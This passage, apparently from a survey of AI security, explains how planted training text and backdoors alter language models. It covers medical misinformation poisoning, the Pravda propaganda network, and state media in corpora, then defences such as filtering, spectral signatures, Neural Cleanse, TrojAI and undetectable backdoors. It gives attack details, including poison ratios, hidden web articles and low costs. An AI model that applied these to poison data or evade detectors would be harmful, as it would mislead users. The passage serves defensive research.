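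Human raters can easily mark down a racist sentence. They are less likely to notice that a model would have judged the same person differently if that person had written in another dialect, because they see only one version of the request. Human feedback may also add to this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which reward models often scored text in white mainstream English higher than text in African American English.

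More recent chatbots have the same bias. Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, between January and March 2026 for *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). He wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content, one in each dialect, and had the models answer yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered yes for texts in African American English.

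| Question | Average difference (percentage points) | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The first question is partly about social convention, so a model could answer "no" because it correctly predicts that many employers would object to the tone. That reasoning does not justify the differences on intelligence or toxicity, since the content was identical. The size of the differences may depend on Törnberg's wording, and Gemini models left 20% to 25% of the dialect questions unanswered, mostly by refusing. The test does not cover models released later in 2026.

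Törnberg found a different pattern when he changed only a person's name in a standard English text. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 points, but 18 of the 19 also rated them as less self-disciplined. He suggests that post-training has overcorrected the bias that auditors check most often without correcting less visible ones. This would explain why the same models favour a Black name and penalise a Black dialect, though he did not compare models before and after post-training.

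The bias also depends on how people use the model. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models were more biased when they compared two tweets than when they judged each one separately, which matters for tasks such as ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect increased the bias further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the race made models more favourable. Post-training may have taught models to be careful about race but not about dialect. The 2026 paper also reports that fine-tuning models to give both versions of a tweet the same score reduced the bias.

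## Propaganda and false facts planted in training text

If training text repeats a false statement often enough, a model may give it to anyone who asks about the subject, without needing a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted false answers to factual questions this way, and Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another. Both groups wrote the poisoned text and trained the models themselves. It is harder to tell whether propaganda on the web has changed a chatbot people use, partly because many chatbots also search the web before they answer.

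### How a repeated falsehood becomes an answer

As in the example of northerners and southerners, a model learns the proportions in its text. If 90 sentences give the correct year in which a bridge opened and 10 otherwise identical ones all give the same wrong year, the model gives the wrong year a probability of 10%. With only 2 correct sentences, the same 10 wrong ones raise it to 83%. A propagandist therefore gains most on subjects that reliable sources rarely cover. Censorship has a similar effect, because it removes true statements. (Real models do more than count, since other facts in the text may support the correct year.)

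Ordinary benchmarks can miss such a change. Many use multiple-choice questions and count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. If the probability of the wrong year rises from 10% to 40% but the correct year is still the most probable, the score stays the same. But a chatbot that picks its words at random according to their probabilities would now give the wrong year in 40% of its answers. A broad test also contains few questions on any one subject. If 5 of 1,000 questions concern the poisoned subject and the model gets 2 more of them wrong, its score falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

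### Medical misinformation in the Pile

Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this with the Pile, a public dataset for training language models. According to TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical falsehoods, then substituted them for 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field.

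Models trained on the altered data made more false statements about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the poison did not cover, a result one would not expect from the simple count above.

The researchers then lowered the share of poisoned text. In the smallest test, described in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content increased by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this rate. If both figures describe the same answers and the increase is in percentage points, a clean model would have been wrong about 2% of the time. If the increase is relative, a clean model would have been wrong nearly 7% of the time, and the poison added very little. Most of the Pile is not about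 vaccines, so the share of poison among texts about vaccines was much higher than 0.001%.

Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so they assume the attacker must poison the same percentage. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than the percentage, but their trigger didn't have to compete with clean text, as vaccine misinformation does. NYU Langone, the hospital whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work by Alber and colleagues, describes the attack as if it had targeted GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the LLaMA 2 figure is a projection.

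The team put the poison directly into the dataset, so the results do not measure how much would get in through a crawler. The team also showed that an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it.

On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones. The benchmarks had few questions on the poisoned topics, but that cannot fully explain the scores, because the models' answers also got worse on other medical subjects. The multiple-choice format may have hidden some of the harm. Changing the prompts and training the models further on example answers did not remove the harm.

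The researchers checked the models' output instead. Their program finds medical terms in an answer and compares the statements about them with a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and it runs on ordinary computers. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, and the check can only be as complete and current as the database. The check also leaves the model unchanged, so it protects users only where somebody runs it.

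### Text learned in training and text fetched by search

A chatbot with live search fetches web pages and adds their text to the prompt before it answers. As with prompt injection, this can change the answer but not the model's parameters. A false article can affect answers within hours of publication, and the company can stop this by blocking the site. To affect a model through training, the article has to be collected in a crawl, pass the filters and be used to train the next model. Blocking the site after that does not undo the effect on the model.

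A link in a chatbot's answer usually means that it found the page through search, but a claim without a link may not have come from training, because the chatbot may have used a page without citing it or made the claim up. To test whether a claim came from training, researchers need to switch search off or, better, control what the model trains on.

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It is separate from the Pravda.ru sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) traces the network to April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated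 that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the intended audience was probably AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Newport and Jankowicz (2025) also say that Russian networks are targeting AI systems, in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

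The evidence that Pravda was meant to influence AI models is indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that someone in the same circles had the idea, but not that Pravda's operators built it for that purpose. A propaganda operation can also publish millions of unread articles to impress its funders.

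Pravda articles can also reach models through better-known sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users of X add to posts.

### Two audits with different prompts

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025 and found much less repetition (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

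| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subject matter | 15 false claims | 13 questions |
| Wording | One third neutral, one third assuming the claim was true, one third designed to produce misinformation | All neutral yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two tests found Pravda links at fairly similar rates, but their rates of repeated false claims differed by a factor of nearly seven, most likely because the prompts differed. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows that this question produced no Pravda links.

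NewsGuard published only the combined result for its three kinds of prompt. If its neutral prompts produced false claims 5% of the time, the other two kinds must have done so about 48% of the time to give that result. That is plausible, since some of the prompts included instructions for getting around the chatbots' safeguards. The 5% figure is a better guide to what happens when a person asks whether a rumour is true, because the combined figure also covers people who already believe the rumour or want help spreading it.

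Other differences probably contributed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caution. NewsGuard's report had also been online for almost seven weeks when Alyukov and colleagues ran their test, so a search could find a correction of several claims. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later published an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot said two claims from NewsGuard's list were false, the Truth Social story and the claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump.

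### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining Pravda links to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. Their three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links in 96 answers. Five questions about obscure details from Pravda stories produced 20 links in 160 answers, and five taken from NewsGuard produced 14 in 160. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

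That does not follow, because a successful campaign would also show up mainly on obscure subjects, where little clean text competes with it. Lawfare describes how both explanations can hold, with propagandists spreading a claim across fringe sites until it fills the void and AI systems then repeating it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, including those that Western media cover well. This is a reasonable argument about the network's intent, but it matters less for the network's effect, since a site that copies everything will fill some voids by accident.

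Their own figures also show that Pravda links do not explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites, and most of those 34 did not support the false claim. Gemini's errors may have come from other websites, from training, or from guessing.

Neither audit can separate these causes, because both tested chatbots that could search the web. NewsGuard's clearest examples suggest that the falsehoods came from search. One chatbot repeated the story about the effigy and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, so the article was too recent to have been in the model's training text. The low rate in the other audit is equally weak evidence about training, because a chatbot that finds a good fact-check through search may answer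 correctly even if its training text contained the falsehood.

### Pravda and RT in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, deals more directly with training data. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these were in a single crawl of about 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it, but their share of the text on an obscure subject could be far higher.

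To look for memorised text, the researchers gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that had only been pretrained, and let it continue without search. They could not test whether a model had learned from the Pravda articles, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of them existed. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

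A site's presence in the archive did not guarantee that the model would reproduce its text. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the material tested. Most pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms, loaded their text with JavaScript, so the crawler saved them without it.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The memorised RT article supports this, although a model that can recite a text may not repeat its claims when answering questions. The evidence on Pravda shows only that its pages are available to developers. DFRLab also warns that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, but that figure comes from work on a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a rare phrase.

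### State media as training text

In the most direct test, Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copied text.

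To measure the effect of state-scripted articles, researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese documents and then asked it 144 questions about China. After training on 6,400 of these articles, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases, where 50% would mean no change. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles, it answered that China is a democracy and not an autocracy.

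Like the experiment that trained GPT-2 on toxic text, this one is causal evidence that training text can change a model's answers. General Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so, so the language alone does not explain the result. But Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese before, and the propaganda was added late in training, so the effect on a commercial model could be smaller. The test also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether the model had learned a particular false fact.

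For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence. Given the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in Chinese and English, human judges who did not know the original language of each answer found the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. The team also compared 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its language. Models answering in the local language were more favourable to the government in countries where the press was less free. The researchers acknowledge that other features of how people write in those languages could account for some of this. Messing, one of the team, repeated the main tests on newer models in 2026 and found the same pattern, with much more memorised text.

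State media make up little of the web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media's share of English FineWeb pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%, so these outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English FineWeb pages. Much of the recent shift happened because independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers.

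The share is far larger in some languages with little web text. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, and government-controlled outlets account for more than half of each share. Li and colleagues also showed that models shift towards a country's position on territorial disputes when given text from its state media before answering. That experiment tested retrieval, so it is evidence about search, not about what models learn from FineWeb.

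At least one developer treats state propaganda as a problem in its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law suppresses opposing views. The concern is that a web crawl collects the state's version of these subjects far more often than the alternatives, even if nobody wrote it with a language model in mind.

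## Finding and removing poison

A developer who holds the training data can check, filter or rewrite it before training. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has only its parameters and some clean test examples, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. If neither finds the poison, whoever runs the model can still limit what it can do.

### Records and hashes

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to take data from trusted sources, record where it came from and who changed it, sign datasets digitally and check files against cryptographic hashes. It discusses the split-view and frontrunning attacks that Carlini and colleagues described and, as they did, recommends hashes to counter split-view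 poisoning.

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and checking it detects any later change to the file. But if the file was already poisoned when the hash was taken, it will still pass the check. A fixed snapshot has the same weakness, which attackers exploit in frontrunning by poisoning the content just before the snapshot is taken.

Records are also useful after an attack. If a developer learns that a source was poisoned, good records show which models trained on it and when, so the developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before then.

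### Filtering

Hu and colleagues give two reasons why their agent backdoor would be hard to filter out. The attack needs so few documents that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. The most effective documents are also ordinary technical prose, with little to mark them as poison. When the trigger is a normal file path, they don't even contain a rare string that a filter could look for.

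Suppose a corpus of a billion documents includes 25,000 poisoned ones, and a filter removes 99% of the poison and 1% of the clean text. Losing about 10 million clean documents matters little to a developer who already discards most of the web, though the losses can affect some groups more than others, as they did with C4's blocklist. The 250 poisoned documents that remain are a larger problem, because that many were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Still, the filter means an attacker needs 100 times as many documents. It would not help against subliminal learning, where a reader could not recognise anything harmful in the lists of numbers.

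### Spectral signatures

Poisoned examples that look normal to a person may look unusual inside the network. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to clean a dataset. The developer first trains a network on the suspect data, then takes all the examples with one label and records the network's internal representation of each, a list of numbers from one of its later layers. If $r_i$ is the representation of example $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average for that label, the main direction of variation is

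$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_{i} \big(u \cdot (r_i - \bar{r})\big)^2$$

and each example gets the outlier score

$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (r_i - \bar{r})\big)^2$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores, repeats the process for every label and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned, so the developer has to estimate the poisoning rate.

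It works because a backdoored network has learned to represent the trigger strongly. Suppose 5 of 100 images labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a sticker, and their representations lie 10 units from the others in one direction. The average moves 0.5 units towards them, so along that direction a clean image scores 0.25 and a poisoned one 90.25. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples lies a distance $d$ from the rest, it adds

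$$\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2$$

to the variance in that direction, which here is 4.75. If the clean images have a variance of no more than 1 in any direction, the sticker accounts for the main direction and the method finds the poison.

The method can fail when the poisoned images lie close to the clean ones. By the same formula, poisoned images only 2 units away add 0.19, and the main direction is then probably an ordinary difference between signs, such as brightness. The method would then remove clean images and leave the poison. It can also miss poison that makes up a small share of the data. One feature-collision image among 900 photographs of dogs adds only 0.11, even at a distance of 10.

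This method depends on the share of poisoned examples within a single label. In Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack, about 11% of the images under a typical target's name were poison, which makes the poison much easier to detect. An attacker who knows about the defence can design poison whose representations resemble those of clean examples. The method is also harder to apply to pretraining text, which has no small set of labels to group the examples by.

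### Rewriting the training data

A developer can also have another language model rewrite every training example to try to remove the trigger or the harmful answer, without knowing which examples are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt tested this on fine-tuning data. For each example, their program searched a trusted dataset for similar harmless examples and gave them to the rewriting model as a guide. They then fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the rewritten data and measured how often the trigger still produced a harmful answer. The table gives averages over five backdoors and the four models.

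| Defence | When it acts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | Before fine-tuning | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with the same instructions but no examples | Before fine-tuning | 40.2% |
| CROW, which penalises inconsistency between layers | During fine-tuning | 68.6% |
| CleanGen, which screens each token for signs of a backdoor | While the model answers | 49.0% |
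| Storing the parameters at lower precision | After fine-tuning | 71.5% |

Rewriting with examples was the best defence on three of the four models. On the fourth, CleanGen reduced the success rate to 14.7%, compared with 16.5% for rewriting. With rewriting, the trigger still worked nearly a third of the time on average, so this defence weakens a backdoor but doesn't reliably prevent it from working.

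Rewriting the training data added a modest amount of time. In one test, fine-tuning and testing an 8-billion-parameter model took 4.7 minutes without a defence, 6.5 minutes with rewriting and 33.7 minutes with CleanGen. Rewriting is done once, whereas CleanGen slows down every answer. On seven standard benchmarks, models trained on a rewritten dataset did as well on average as models trained on the original, or slightly better.

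Halloran and Bhatt also tested poison without a trigger by recreating an attack by Bowen and colleagues, who hid helpful answers to harmful requests among harmless examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 72.0% after training on the poisoned data and 33.4% after training on the rewritten data. Rewriting without examples left the rate at 49.2%. The paper includes a proof that harmless examples always raise the chance of a harmless rewrite, but the proof does not give the size of the increase, so these measurements are the better guide.

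Rewriting probably works best on openly harmful text. A model told to make text safe would probably leave a false date, or a polite sentence praising one company, unchanged. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting toxic sentences politely reduced the trained models' bias surprisingly little. The experiments also used small fine-tuning sets, and rewriting trillions of tokens of pretraining text would be a much larger job.

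### Votes from separate models

The defences so far try to remove poison and can fail without anyone noticing. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead limits how much any one example can affect. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and gives the answer that gets the most votes. A hash of each example's contents determines which part it goes into, so an added example cannot move the others and can affect only one model.

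Suppose 1,001 models vote on a road sign, with 621 for "stop" and 380 for "speed limit". In the worst case, each poisoned example controls one model completely and moves its vote from one answer to the other. If the leading answer has $A$ votes and the runner-up has $B$, then $p$ such examples cannot change the result as long as

$$A - p > B + p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{A - B}{2}$$

Here that limit is 120.5. "Stop" still wins 501 to 500 after 120 votes move, but loses if one more does. The guarantee therefore covers up to 120 examples that an attacker adds or deletes. It covers only 60 alterations, because altering an existing example removes it from one part and may add it to another, which affects two models.

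The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like and however clever the attacker is. It also covers backdoors, because the vote can take place on an image that contains the trigger. But it applies to one input at a time. If the vote on another sign is 510 to 491, the guarantee covers at most nine poisoned examples. It also means only that the poison did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

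Splitting the training data among many models lowers accuracy because each model learns from very little of it. Dividing the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 1,001 parts would leave about 50 images for each model. Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the answers for at least half of the handwritten digits in their test would withstand more than 500 added images. With 50 models, the guarantee for half of the CIFAR-10 images covered only nine added images, whereas Geiping and colleagues altered 500 images in their gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10. Together, the 50 models were right about 70% of the time, while a single network trained on all the data can exceed 90%.

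Training does not have to take much more compute than usual, since each example still goes to only one model. Using the system takes much more, because every question goes to all 1,001 models. For a language model, the loss of quality would be severe. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens would give each model about 11 billion. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 550 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size the whole corpus could support. Even then, 250 poisoned documents could reach 250 of the models, more than the 120 in the example.

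### Searching for the smallest trigger

A user can look for a backdoor in a finished model. The best-known method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), needs the model's parameters and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but no poisoned ones.

A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored classifier call any sign a speed limit. To make it call any sign "yield", when "yield" has no backdoor, an attacker would have to cover much more of the picture. For every label $z$, the method therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to clean images of everything else:

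$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}((1-m) \odot x + m \odot t),\, z\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

This formula stamps a pattern $t$ through a mask $m$, as the BadNets formula does, but here the defender is searching for the pattern. The first term is small when the stamped images get the label $z$. In the second term, $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a larger patch. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

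They then test whether any label's patch is unusually small. They find the median patch size, then the median distance of the patches from that size. Suppose seven labels need patches of 12, 85, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 88, 15, 10, 0, 5, 10 and 20, whose median is 10. Multiplying 10 by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The 12-pixel patch is 88 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 88/14.8, or about 5.9. The method treats a label as backdoored if its patch is small and its index is above 2.

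Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They had trained four using the BadNets method, to recognise digits, German traffic signs and two sets of faces. The other two were face-recognition networks from the Trojaning Attack. All six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. For the traffic signs, the recovered patch had a size of 14.7 pixels, close to the real trigger's 16, and appeared in the same corner.

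In one network backdoored with the Trojaning Attack, the recovered patch was less than a tenth the size of the real trigger and in a different place. It still activated the backdoor, so the method can detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger.

The method was less precise at identifying individual labels. In a face network with 1,283 labels, it found the right one but also flagged 23 others. The threshold of 2 is too loose for a network with so many labels, because a normal distribution would put about 29 of them that far below the median by chance. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra labels deserve attention anyway, because small patches can also make the network output them.

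The search for that network took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping most searches early, and finishing only those for the most suspicious labels and a random sample, reduced the time to 1.3 hours. Without this shortcut, searching the largest networks could take up to 17 days.

Attackers can break the assumptions behind Neural Cleanse. It is designed for small triggers, so a faint pattern across the whole image may escape detection. It relies on most labels being clean, but in the all-to-all attack on handwritten digits every label is a target, so none stands out. It also relies on the trigger working on images of every kind, but the original road-sign attack affected only stop signs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might restrict a trigger deliberately to avoid detection, and they propose a variant of the search for that case. The everyday objects that Wenger and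 colleagues used as triggers also evaded Neural Cleanse.

### Pruning the trigger neurons

In the BadNets road-sign network, some neurons were active only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses this to remove backdoors. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes the least active neurons first, without needing to know the trigger. But an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary images also use. The defender therefore fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data, which changes those shared neurons too. In some cases, pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean data by only 0.4%.

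Wang and colleagues had less success with the method, which quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign network. Their own removal methods had the advantage of starting from a recovered trigger. In the second-to-last layer of their networks, the 1% of neurons most associated with the trigger were enough to activate the backdoor, and were on average three to seven times as active on triggered images as on clean ones. A defender who has recovered the trigger can prune these neurons directly. The defender can also add the trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels and train the network on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

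### TrojAI

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competitions. In each round, the test team trained clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted programs that estimated how likely each secret model was to be backdoored. The models classified images, found objects, analysed text, controlled agents in simple games and detected malware.

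The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The table shows the best result the report lists in selected rounds for methods that try to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does.

| Round | Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
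| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 0.94 |
| September 2021 | Question-answering models | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Network-traffic classifiers | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

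Most of these scores are high, but detectors with such scores would still raise many false alarms if backdoors were rare. About half the models in the collections that the report describes were backdoored. If instead 10 of 10,000 public models were backdoored, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

Some false alarms point to a real weakness. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its data, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit it much like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. They are worth finding, but they make it harder to show that somebody tampered with a model.

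The other approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical patterns in the parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast, but works best when the models are small and the backdoor detector can learn from a reference set of known clean and backdoored models. Both approaches transferred poorly between kinds of model. Object-detection models, for example, have so many boxes and labels to search that existing methods took an average of 50 hours per model, while the competition allowed 10 minutes. One team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes and labels early.

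### Why language models are harder

The perfect score in April 2024 came from a round that tested a narrow kind of backdoor. The triggers and target behaviours were both fixed pieces of text, and a backdoored model qualified only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The score therefore doesn't contradict the final report's summary, which calls language models an unsolved security challenge.

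Reconstructing a text trigger is difficult because, as in *Winter Soldier*, tokens cannot change gradually. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so there are about 2.6 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. One team also searched over weighted mixtures of tokens, but slowly forced each mixture towards a single token. For models that classify text, removing the triggers it found lowered the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

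A chatbot can also write almost any answer, so there is no short list of labels to check. BAIT, a winning method in the language-model round, searches for the target text instead of the trigger. It makes the model begin its reply with each token in the vocabulary in turn and compares the continuations across many ordinary prompts. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but a model that has learned one fixed reply tends to complete it once it has the first token, even without the trigger. In a wider test on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from earlier work.

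This should work much less well when the attacker's behaviour has no fixed wording, as with a model that obeys any harmful request or writes a different security flaw each time. Weaker backdoors, which can still help an attacker if the trigger comes up often, were also harder to find. The test team tried the four best detectors, all of which had perfect scores, on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing, though 12 models are too few for a precise estimate. In an earlier group of question-answering models, by contrast, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

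Reese and colleagues also describe tests of linear probes on backdoors in 40 language models. The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993 at recognising when the backdoor was active. The best probes did less well, with an average AUC of 0.865, when the target text could appear anywhere after the trigger rather than only directly after it. But the researchers trained the probes on inputs containing the real trigger, which a defender does not normally have.

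*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, proposes a way to find the trigger for a backdoor in a language model. The method relies on the observation that models often memorise their poisoned examples. A scanner prompts the model to reproduce text from its training, then looks for fragments in the output that might be triggers. It tests each candidate for signs of a backdoor, such as a sudden change in the model's answers or unusual patterns in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word affects the processing of the others. The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the target behaviour, and it recovered working triggers from several kinds of model. It does need the model's parameters, so a customer who only has access to a chatbot cannot use it. It also works best when the trigger leads to a predictable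 reply, and it would have little to search if the model had not memorised its poisoned examples.

### Scores for removal

Late in the programme, TrojAI also tested how well teams could repair a backdoored model. For classifiers it used a fidelity score:

$$\frac{\text{attack success before} - \text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

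A repair that lowers the attack success rate from 95% to 19% (an 80% reduction) and accuracy from 90% to 85.5% (95% of the original) scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. For a clean model the first factor is 1, so the score reflects only how much accuracy is lost to an unnecessary repair.

Pruning weights scored 0.52 in the image round. Triggers still worked on 24% of images after pruning, and accuracy on unpoisoned models fell to 51%. A method that corrects the network's internal activations while it runs scored at least 0.94, reducing the attack success rate to 7% and keeping accuracy at 96% or more. But its designers had trained it on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and a defender facing a new kind of model or trigger would not have such a collection.

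Safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, and Reese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about repair in general. Repair methods reduce the threat, but nobody can be sure that a repaired model is clean.

### Undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, however good the detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using ideas from cryptography. Let $M$ be a model from an honest trainer and $\tilde{M}$ one from a dishonest trainer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $D$ that runs in a reasonable time,

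$$\big|\Pr[D(M) = 1] - \Pr[D(\tilde{M}) = 1]\big|$$

is negligible, where $D = 1$ means that the test reports a backdoor. In other words, the test flags honest and backdoored models equally often, apart from a difference too small to matter.

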